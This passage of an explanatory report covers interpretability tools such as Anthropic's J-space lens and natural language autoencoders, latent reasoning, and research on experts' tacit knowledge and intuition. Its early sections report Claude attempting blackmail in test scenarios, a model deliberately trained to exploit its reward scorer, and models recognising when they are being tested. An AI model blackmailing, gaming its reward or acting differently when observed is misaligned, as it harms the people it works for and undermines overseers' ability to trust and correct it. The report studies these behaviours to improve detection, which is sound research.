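Nanda has a more mundane explanation for part of the effect. Deleting the pattern for "test" may stop Claude from writing the word, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will reason differently from there on. The original runs give some reason to think this doesn't explain the whole effect. Claude didn't mention a test in about 52 of them, and it never attempted blackmail in those either. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce a 7% rate, there should have been three or four attempts. Nanda also thinks some real effect is likely, though the experiment can't measure its size.

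The researchers also examined a model that other Anthropic staff had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing in its J-space, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version without the secret training. Nanda is impressed by this result because other researchers had to work hard to find that model's goal. But he warns that such narrow training may keep a goal constantly active in a model, which might not happen if the model had picked up a bad goal naturally.

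### What the lens misses

The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a researcher who sees "dog", "man" and "bite" can't tell from the list who bit whom.

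Because the lens relies on an average, it is only roughly right about any particular text, and some of its lists make no sense. It finds almost nothing in about the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether these layers contain nothing Claude could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

The largest gap is that the lens does not show what happens outside the J-space. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out as automatically as it breaks lines, without any word in the J-space revealing it. The researchers therefore do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to ensure that a model is safe. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators then check by other means.

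### Turning activations into sentences

Two months before the J-space paper, Anthropic had published a method that isn't limited to single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two modified copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

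$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean vector}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions capture much but not all of an activation.

A description could score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. The researchers checked for this by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

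It is harder to establish whether that meaning is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in several ways, beginning with claims anyone can check. The descriptions often include statements about the text the model has been reading, and many of these are false. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

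In a second test, the researchers edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits and carrots. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice and the carrots to cheese, turned both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". The word "mouse" in the edit could have been enough to cause this, so they tried an edit that didn't name the outcome. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but a hidden instruction offered a reward for even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often.

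The most convincing check of the descriptions came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

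No such check exists for whether a model privately believes it is being tested. The researchers could only vary how realistic a test looked, and the descriptions changed accordingly. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed awareness of a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The contrast is good evidence that the method detects something real, but the 26% is not a precise measurement of how often Claude noticed it was being tested.

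Anthropic also gave the method to an AI system that had to find the hidden aim of a deliberately mistrained model. The system succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The method is slow because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe a single vector.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

The models discussed so far all write in words when they need more steps. Coconut can run several passes without writing anything by feeding its final vector back in as its next input, and CODI, a similar design, can also run several passes this way. Decoding their intermediate vectors therefore tests more directly whether people can follow reasoning that skips language.

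Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models of both kinds to use six such vectors before answering. They first tested whether the models needed the vectors by removing all six, and the models gave almost exactly the same answers on two sets of logic puzzles. Earlier researchers had suggested that Coconut solved these puzzles by exploring many paths at once in its hidden steps. This result makes that unlikely, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the good scores to the models' training instead.

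The models did need the vectors for arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carmen solved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the models had to calculate her total time. The researchers converted each vector into its ten most likely tokens. The most likely token was 30 for one vector, 40 for a later one and 70 for the last, which matches the expected steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers could find a complete set of expected steps for up to 65 to 93% of the problems that the models solved correctly.

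That search requires knowing the right steps beforehand, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't. It proposes a step that a vector might represent, changes the numbers in the problem, and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should if the vector does represent that step. This produced a verified set of steps for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. A user could therefore treat a failure to decode the reasoning as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

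These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy case. The models were tiny by current standards, and both were trained on worked solutions, which made them likely to imitate human steps. Nanda warns that a model with much more training in latent reasoning may drift away from patterns that correspond to words.

Some unstated steps can be read from a chess network, which doesn't use words at all. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, as it chose moves in a single pass, without the program's usual search. In positions with one clear best line of play, the researchers could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activations for squares where future moves would land was also unusually damaging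 to its choice of move. At least in those positions, the network does some looking ahead, even though its choice looks like instant recognition from outside.

The researchers could find this because they already knew which future moves to look for. Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar case in which another researcher found an internal map of the chessboard in a language model trained on written records of games. He too could compare what he found with a real board. If a network has learned a useful step that no person has thought of, no word exists for it that the lens could display, and researchers don't have a known answer to search for.

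## Can people be taught what an expert or a machine knows but cannot say?

Teaching is another way to access unstated knowledge. If beginners learn a rule or study some examples and can then do what the expert or machine does, they have learned at least part of the skill, even if nobody has examined the expert's brain or the machine's activations. Researchers have tried this with knowledge drawn from chick sexers, nurses, an image-recognition network and a chess program.

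### A rule that took a minute to learn

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, so they don't waste feed on the males. A chick sexer opens the chick's vent and examines the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Philosophers like to cite chick sexers as people who know something without having reasons. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

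In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) found that a few sentences can convey much of the skill. Biederman had tried now and then for almost two decades to tell the sexes apart in a published set of 18 pictures, and failed. He then met Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once the researchers knew where to look, they saw that the male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or curves inwards.

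The researchers wrote a page of instructions on where to find the bead and how to judge its shape. Then 36 students and university staff with no experience sorted the 18 pictures twice. About half spent a minute reading the instructions between rounds, and their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The others had no instructions, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72%.

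The students had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals can press on a live chick to bring out the shape of the bead. The students had not learned to handle a chick. The researchers had also found the rule using the same 18 pictures that the students sorted, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule works on new pictures.

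The rule is also not enough for the job. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97% accurate lost money. Sexers told the researchers that they had reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but had needed years to learn all the rare types, in which the bead's shape may not be clear.

Chick sexers could put more of their skill into words than its reputation suggests. They knew they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked the results.

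### Interviews about real cases

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes sense that a premature baby has an infection before they can say why. In 1993 the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter described using structured interviews to recover the signs behind such hunches. Some of these signs were not in the textbooks.

They used the Critical Decision method, in which nurses recall a particular baby rather than give general rules. The interviewer takes them back through the events, asking what they noticed at each point and what they thought it meant. This makes it harder to answer with textbook knowledge, as people tend to do when simply asked for their reasons. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method with 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five who had worked in intensive care for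 only one to three years. Interviewing both groups can help separate the signs that only experts look for from those every nurse knows.

The interviews still rely on memory, and nurses are likely to remember the babies they were right about. Suppose 5 out of 100 babies have an infection, and 4 of those 5 are unusually limp. If 20 of the 95 healthy babies are limp too, only 4 of the 24 limp babies are infected. Interviews about infected babies would include those 4 but leave out the 20 healthy babies who were also limp.

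According to its grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, the project planned to have experienced and novice nurses judge whether a summary of the interviews was valid and useful. Their approval would be encouraging, but they might also approve of a list that sounded right and didn't work. A related project, also on Grantome, aimed to help inexperienced nurses spot a serious bowel disease in premature babies. The direct test of such a list is whether new nurses who are given it detect more cases without many more false alarms.

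### Differences nobody had noticed

Carlson could at least circle the right part of a picture, but eye doctors had no such expert to ask about sex differences in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They could not tell a patient's sex from a photograph of it, although neural networks could.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out to learn what such a network had found:

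1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They made images that highlighted the areas the network relied on most, and altered other photographs to look more male or more female to the network. These suggested 14 possible differences between the sexes.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine of them.
4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs and confirmed five.

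Four of the five differences are in the blood vessels. In male eyes the vessels are longer in total, have more branches and more branching points, and cover more of one quarter of the retina. The fifth is a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These are slight differences in averages.

The researchers then showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 other people pairs of photographs and asked which eye was male. Both groups were right about 52% of the time, no better than guessing. After 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%, so years of examining retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare the task to chick sexing, where finding the rule also seems harder than applying it.

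Researchers usually rate such networks by the chance that, given one male and one female eye, the network gives the male eye the higher "male" score, which can be compared with these figures. This network scored 66% on one set of photographs and 73% on another, so people did about as well as the network they had learned from. But a network that other researchers trained on almost 1.8 million photographs scored 97%. People who score 66% beat guessing by 16 points, about a third of that network's 47-point margin. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, says in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that more differences remain to be discovered.

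It is also unclear how much the stated rules helped. The training included 50 practice pairs, with the correct answer shown after each, so people may have learned something from the photographs that nobody had described. The strongest of the five differences, the number of points where vessels branch or end, had an effect size of 0.3 in the last set of photographs. That means the male and female averages were 0.3 standard deviations apart. If the values follow a bell curve, someone who always picks the eye with more of these points will be right in

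$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 58\%$$

of pairs, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. People did better than that. They may have combined several differences, had easier photographs, or learned from practice alone. A comparison group that practised without hearing the rules would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Lessons without words

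Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

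They did not know in advance what they were looking for, so they began with AlphaZero's own choices. They compared the line of play it preferred in a position with an inferior line it had considered, and searched for a pattern $v$ that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. They called each such pattern a concept, then looked for other positions that showed it.

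To find out whether a concept was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these did not seem different enough from what human games contain.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

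| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, and the researchers themselves have trouble describing the concepts. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing. Schut and colleagues put this position under the same concept as another that looks quite different, and admit that it may not be clear what the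 two share.

The experiment is too small to prove much. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, but they were tested on only about four positions per concept before and after the teaching, so one or two lucky answers make a large difference. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than the chosen ones. They did not try random positions with the grandmasters, so it is uncertain whether the grandmasters learned these concepts or a more general lesson about how AlphaZero plays.

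### Whether the pupil uses the same method

A child who learns to carry the one will get the same sums right as Claude, which adds differently. Pupils can therefore match an expert's results without learning the expert's method.

Mistakes are more revealing, because two methods that agree on easy cases often fail on different hard ones. Biederman and Shiffrar compared which pictures the students and the professionals got wrong. Before the instructions, the two groups' scores on each picture had a correlation of only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. All five professionals misjudged a female whose bead curved inwards but seemed to bulge from the camera's angle. This is good evidence that professionals use the shape of the bead when a picture is difficult. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chicks, which they may recognise at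 once as a familiar type. The sexers said they used both methods.

Delavari and colleagues have weaker evidence about their network's method. The network suggested the 14 differences, and the researchers confirmed five by measuring eyes. This shows that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but not that the network uses the differences. They could test this by lightening the ring around the optic disc in a photograph and seeing whether the network's answer changes, much as Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Other evidence suggests that the list of confirmed differences is incomplete. Korot, Pontikos and Liu report that their own network was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes but only 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the small area responsible for the sharpest vision. None of the five confirmed differences concerns the fovea. Delavari's team proposed one that did,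 but it failed the final check.

The original method may not matter to someone who only wants a reliable rule. If a checklist based on nurses' hunches predicts infection, a hospital can use it for that reason alone. But the hospital can't tell from the checklist's results whether to trust the nurses when they disagree with it, since they may be responding to something it leaves out.

### When teaching fails

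Biederman's long struggle with the 18 pictures shows why we shouldn't conclude too much from a failure. All but one of the other psychologists he asked admitted that they couldn't see the difference either. They only needed someone to show them where to look, but they could reasonably have decided that nobody could learn it from pictures.

Pupils can also understand an idea and still not use it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. They had thought of the move but lacked AlphaZero's judgment of how good it was.

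Some machine knowledge may be hard to teach because it doesn't match the ideas people already have. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers that account for its best play. Explaining such a network's moves in ordinary chess terms might therefore fail, though people could still learn from examples, as they seem to have done with AlphaZero.

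How worrying it is when a skill can't be taught depends on what other evidence there is that the expert has it. Nobody can yet teach people to judge sex from a retinal photograph with 97% accuracy, but the network's score shows that the information is in the photograph. Horsey notes that wine experts also have a reputation for knowing things they can't explain. If a taster has never taken a blind test and no pupil can learn to reproduce the taster's verdicts, the skill may be hard to teach or may not exist. A blind tasting would be a better way to find out than more lessons.

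## When are unexplained human judgments right, and can the person tell?

Few professionals take a test like a blind tasting. A fire captain who feels that a floor is about to collapse usually has no score to show, and neither does a manager with a good feeling about an applicant. Others still have to decide whether to act on the feeling. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, known for showing how well it can work, published a joint account of when they should.

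### Commanders who never made a decision

In the mid-1980s Klein set out to learn how fire commanders choose what to do when they have only seconds. Klein (2011) recalls in *Insight* that the first commander he interviewed had been in charge for 12 years and couldn't think of a single decision he had ever made. The commander said he just followed procedures, but when Klein asked to see the manual, he said it wasn't written down.

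Another commander had arrived at a house with smoke coming from the back. He thought it was a kitchen fire, sent his crew inside with a hose, and didn't think he had decided anything. Klein asked why the crew hadn't stayed outside and sprayed water through a back window. The commander said this would have pushed the fire further into the house. He hadn't compared the two methods at the time, but he could still explain why one was better.

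Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about unusual fires they had fought, and identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. Commanders showed signs of comparing options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it. Some also imagined carrying out a plan before committing to it. One commander, who had to rescue a semi-conscious woman from the supports of a road sign above a highway, thought of attaching a harness from behind, pictured how her back would sag as she rose, and rejected the idea.

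The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options, and they asked about deliberate comparison first, so they probably didn't steer the commanders towards talking about intuition. But they relied on the commanders' memories, and their figures describe how commanders chose without measuring how often they chose well.

### A conviction that predicted nothing

Kahneman started from his own failure as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how that person would do in combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

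In 1955 he read a book by Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, that helped him make sense of the experience. Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at college and whether released prisoners would offend again. The formulas did better in almost every case.

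### What the two agreed on

Kahneman and Klein accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory. So people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains cues with a stable connection to what happens next, and they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, even if nobody can name the sign. But if public information showed that a share price was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed it up. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust an experienced fire commander's feeling about a building over an experienced trader's feeling about a share, however sure the trader is. Cues can be useful without being certain. Poker players often lose with a good bet, but good bets make money over many hands, so players can learn to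 spot them.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease, which would have made his record look excellent. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

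In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on experts in many occupations. He found skill among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Among other differences, the skilled group had more predictable outcomes and better feedback. But Shanteau looked for these differences after sorting the occupations, so his lists illustrate the role of predictability and feedback better than they test it.

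Auditors may be good at judging a firm's unpaid bills and much worse at sensing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and a financial analyst who understands a company well may have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. A person's job title or reputation is therefore not enough reason to trust their judgment on a particular task.

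Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee skill either. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn which young players would succeed, but many gave too much weight to how a player looked.

The account also risks being circular. Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the events were unpredictable. If every failure by experts is taken as proof of an unpredictable environment, no failure can count against the account. An independent measure of predictability would solve this, and statistical formulas provide a partial one. If a formula can forecast an outcome, useful cues exist, and anyone who does worse with the same information is not making full use of them.

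### What they still disputed

Klein and Kahneman both reject simply going with one's gut. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein says that a gut feeling is an important piece of data that people must examine. But they disagree about unique or nearly unique problems, such as whether to buy another company. Klein thinks such decisions have enough structure for experienced executives to listen to their intuitions, while Kahneman trusts intuition much less when people haven't dealt with the same thing many times.

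They also disagree about checklists. Klein wants his pilot to use one before take-off, but he thinks confusing situations call for expertise, since somebody has to judge whether the condition for each step holds. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in those situations, because a list may stop them from becoming overconfident.

Their third disagreement is about when to use intuition. In *When to Consult Your Intuition*, Klein describes a problem the Israeli army gave Kahneman in the 1950s. Army interviewers talked to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and formed a general impression, which predicted very little. Kahneman had the interviewers rate six traits from factual questions instead. When they objected to switching off their intuition, he let them finish by imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving a mark out of five. The new ratings predicted success much better than the old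 impressions, and to Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive mark did just as well as the ratings.

Kahneman concluded that people should delay their intuitions until they have the facts. Klein replies that by then the first impression may be lost, and that a firefighter has no time to rate six traits of a fire. He accepts Kahneman's advice for hiring, where his own gut feelings have been wrong. The army's experience doesn't show that delaying intuition helps, because the later impressions were also based on better information, and the improvement may have come more from the questions than from the delay.

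### Experts against formulas

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early test of a formula against expert judgment, in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners seeking parole, such as whether a man had held a job, and added up one point for each favourable fact. He then compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

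| Who predicted | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. They also produced an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Kahneman and Klein count 63 studies in which formulas did better, 8 in which experts did, and 65 with no real difference. Recht cites a 2006 review of 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured formulas and 10% favoured clinicians.

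One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he found the weights on those scales that best reproduced the clinician's judgments, then used them to diagnose new cases. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they gave the same answer to the same case every time.

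A small calculation shows how much inconsistency can cost. Suppose a clinician's usual way of weighing the scales has a correlation of 0.5 with the true diagnosis. Fatigue, mood and the previous patient also affect the clinician, so that the actual judgments have a correlation of only 0.7 with that usual way. If these departures are random, the judgments have a correlation with the truth of

$$0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$$

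Goldberg's method also recovered how much weight the clinicians gave to each scale, which they may not have been able to state. The art dealer with ten small cues could get a set of weights the same way if someone had recorded the cues.

Recht thinks the contest favours formulas "almost by definition", because forecasters must choose one of a few possible outcomes and are scored only on their average. If 100 patients have identical files and 70 of them will recover, a formula that predicts recovery for everyone will be right 70 times. A clinician who guesses which 30 won't recover will be right about 58 times (49 of the 70 and 9 of the 30). Clinicians can beat the formula only if they notice something that isn't in the file. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg, so will probably stay at home.

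The argument is sound but can't be the whole explanation. In the studies Meehl reviewed, clinicians usually had more information than the formula used and still predicted less accurately. Either they noticed few "broken legs", meaning rare facts that justify overriding the formula, or they also thought they saw them in cases where there were none.

Human judgment has done better in more recent medical studies. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with statistical models at predicting patient outcomes. The usual measure is the chance that a patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. The median was 73% for the models and 71% for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 35 favoured clinicians, 31 favoured models and 58 showed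 no significant difference. The reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence that clinicians now match the models. The result does fit the two conditions, since Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly predictable environment and many of the earlier results in which models outperformed people came from clinical psychology.

Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to clearly outperform people when cues are faint, because people miss the cues or use them inconsistently. They expect the same when an environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. This is one reason to let a computer run an airport train. Between these extremes, when good cues exist and feedback is quick, people usually find the cues.

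### Right the first time

Laboratory puzzles allow a closer look at how a right answer arrives. The best known is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. If it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Calling the price of the ball $x$ gives

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 0.05$$

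Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at leading American universities get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, as do up to 90% elsewhere. For years psychologists assumed that everyone first thinks of the wrong answer, 10 cents, and that careful people then correct it.

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, tested this assumption in seven studies. People had to answer almost at once while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity to work out the answer. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. Many of those who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had already given it the first time. Most people were wrong both times, so the result applies only to the minority who solve the problem.

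*Slower is not always better* reports a seemingly contrary finding, that people who got the bat-and-ball problem right took longer than those who said 10 cents. But someone who thinks of 5 cents at once may still spend time checking it. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with being right from the start (0.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (0.22). Most educated adults solved many equations of this kind at school, so correct first answers may be another case of practice turning reasoning into recognition.

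In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) used the same method with word puzzles. People saw three words, such as "extinguisher", "truck" and "camp", and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("fire"). They solved about half the puzzles when they had six or eight seconds and had to remember a pattern at the same time. With unlimited time they solved about two-thirds, and they had already given more than 70% of those right answers under the time limit. For the hardest puzzles, that figure was only about a third. The researchers excluded every trial in which someone missed the deadline or forgot the pattern, which removed between a fifth and over a third of all trials. Trials in which people needed longer were more likely to be excluded, so the true share of immediate solutions is probably lower.

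People who quickly reach a right answer can't always explain why it is right. Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, asked people to justify their answers to the bat-and-ball problem and two other kinds of problem. In one block people had to choose an answer quickly, but they always had as much time as they wanted to justify it. In two of the three tasks, people who were right after a quick choice were less likely to name the correct principle than those who were right after thinking it over. The researchers suggest that deliberation often serves to find reasons for an answer people already have. If so, the lack of a good reason after a fast answer is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

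### What a feeling of certainty is worth

People who can't give reasons for a judgment may still feel sure or unsure of it, but there are reasons to doubt that this feeling is a useful guide to whether they are right. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) argue that people who stop at their first intuition know of only one answer, so they see no conflict. People who get past the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem have usually thought of both answers and can see why the first was tempting.

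But people who get it wrong can still have some sense of their error. In *Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019), people guessed again after answering the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had said 10 cents mostly guessed a smaller amount the second time. They seem to have sensed that their answer was too high without knowing the right one.

Cortial, Prado and Caparos describe a common theory in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*: an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, error or uncertainty, and the strength of that feeling determines whether people think again. Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested this in 2011 with four kinds of reasoning problem. People gave a quick answer, rated how right it felt, and could then reconsider. The less right an answer felt, the longer they spent reconsidering it and the more often they changed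 it. However, the feeling depended on how easily the answer had come to mind. A wrong answer that comes to mind very easily, such as "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, can therefore feel right, so people may not reconsider it.

Confidence was a better guide in the word puzzles. Beucler and De Neys found that people felt surer of right first answers than of wrong ones. Their explanation is that people notice almost immediately when a word doesn't combine with all three clues. An interviewer gets no such feedback, because nothing in the room conflicts with a mistaken impression of a recruit.

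The same difference helps explain research on sudden insight. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues asked people to say whether each solution to a puzzle had come suddenly or step by step. In word puzzles, 94% of the sudden solutions were right, compared with 78% of the others, and sudden solutions were also right more often in picture puzzles. The researchers think that an insight tends to arrive complete or not at all, while someone working step by step can offer a half-finished guess when time is running out. Because people labelled their own solutions, they may also have been more likely to call a solution sudden when it obviously fitted.

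Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can mistake an "aha" feeling about one thing for a sign that something else is true. They asked 300 people to judge whether claims were true. Some claims contained a scrambled word that people had to solve first, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Solving the word made claims seem truer, even false ones, although it is no evidence for the claim. The effect was greatest when the solution came with an "aha". Part of the effect might come from people who already half-believed a claim and so found its scrambled word easier to solve, but the experiment still gives good reason not to treat the feeling as proof. People can trust an insight about a word puzzle mainly because they can see that the answer fits, but a theory about a colleague's motives can produce the same feeling without any such test.

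Confidence also misleads, according to Kahneman and Klein, because people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, and repeated evidence is very consistent. The art dealer who counts five oddities twice will feel surer than the evidence allows. Success can also mislead. If 1,000 managers each take five gambles with even odds, about 31 will win all five by luck, and the winners and their colleagues are likely to credit the winners' judgment. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that companies tend to choose their leaders from among such people.

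### How to measure whether someone knows

Researchers can check calibration by comparing how sure people say they are with how often they are right. For example, three doctors might each make 100 diagnoses and get 80 right.

| Doctor | Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| A | 70% | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| B | 95% | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| C | 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) |

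Doctor B is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Doctors A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's confidence helps to find the mistakes. If a colleague reviews the 60 cases about which A was less sure, they will see 18 of A's 20 errors. Reviewing 60 of C's cases at random would catch about 12 errors. To be useful, a feeling of certainty therefore has to match accuracy on average and also tend to be stronger when the judgment is right.

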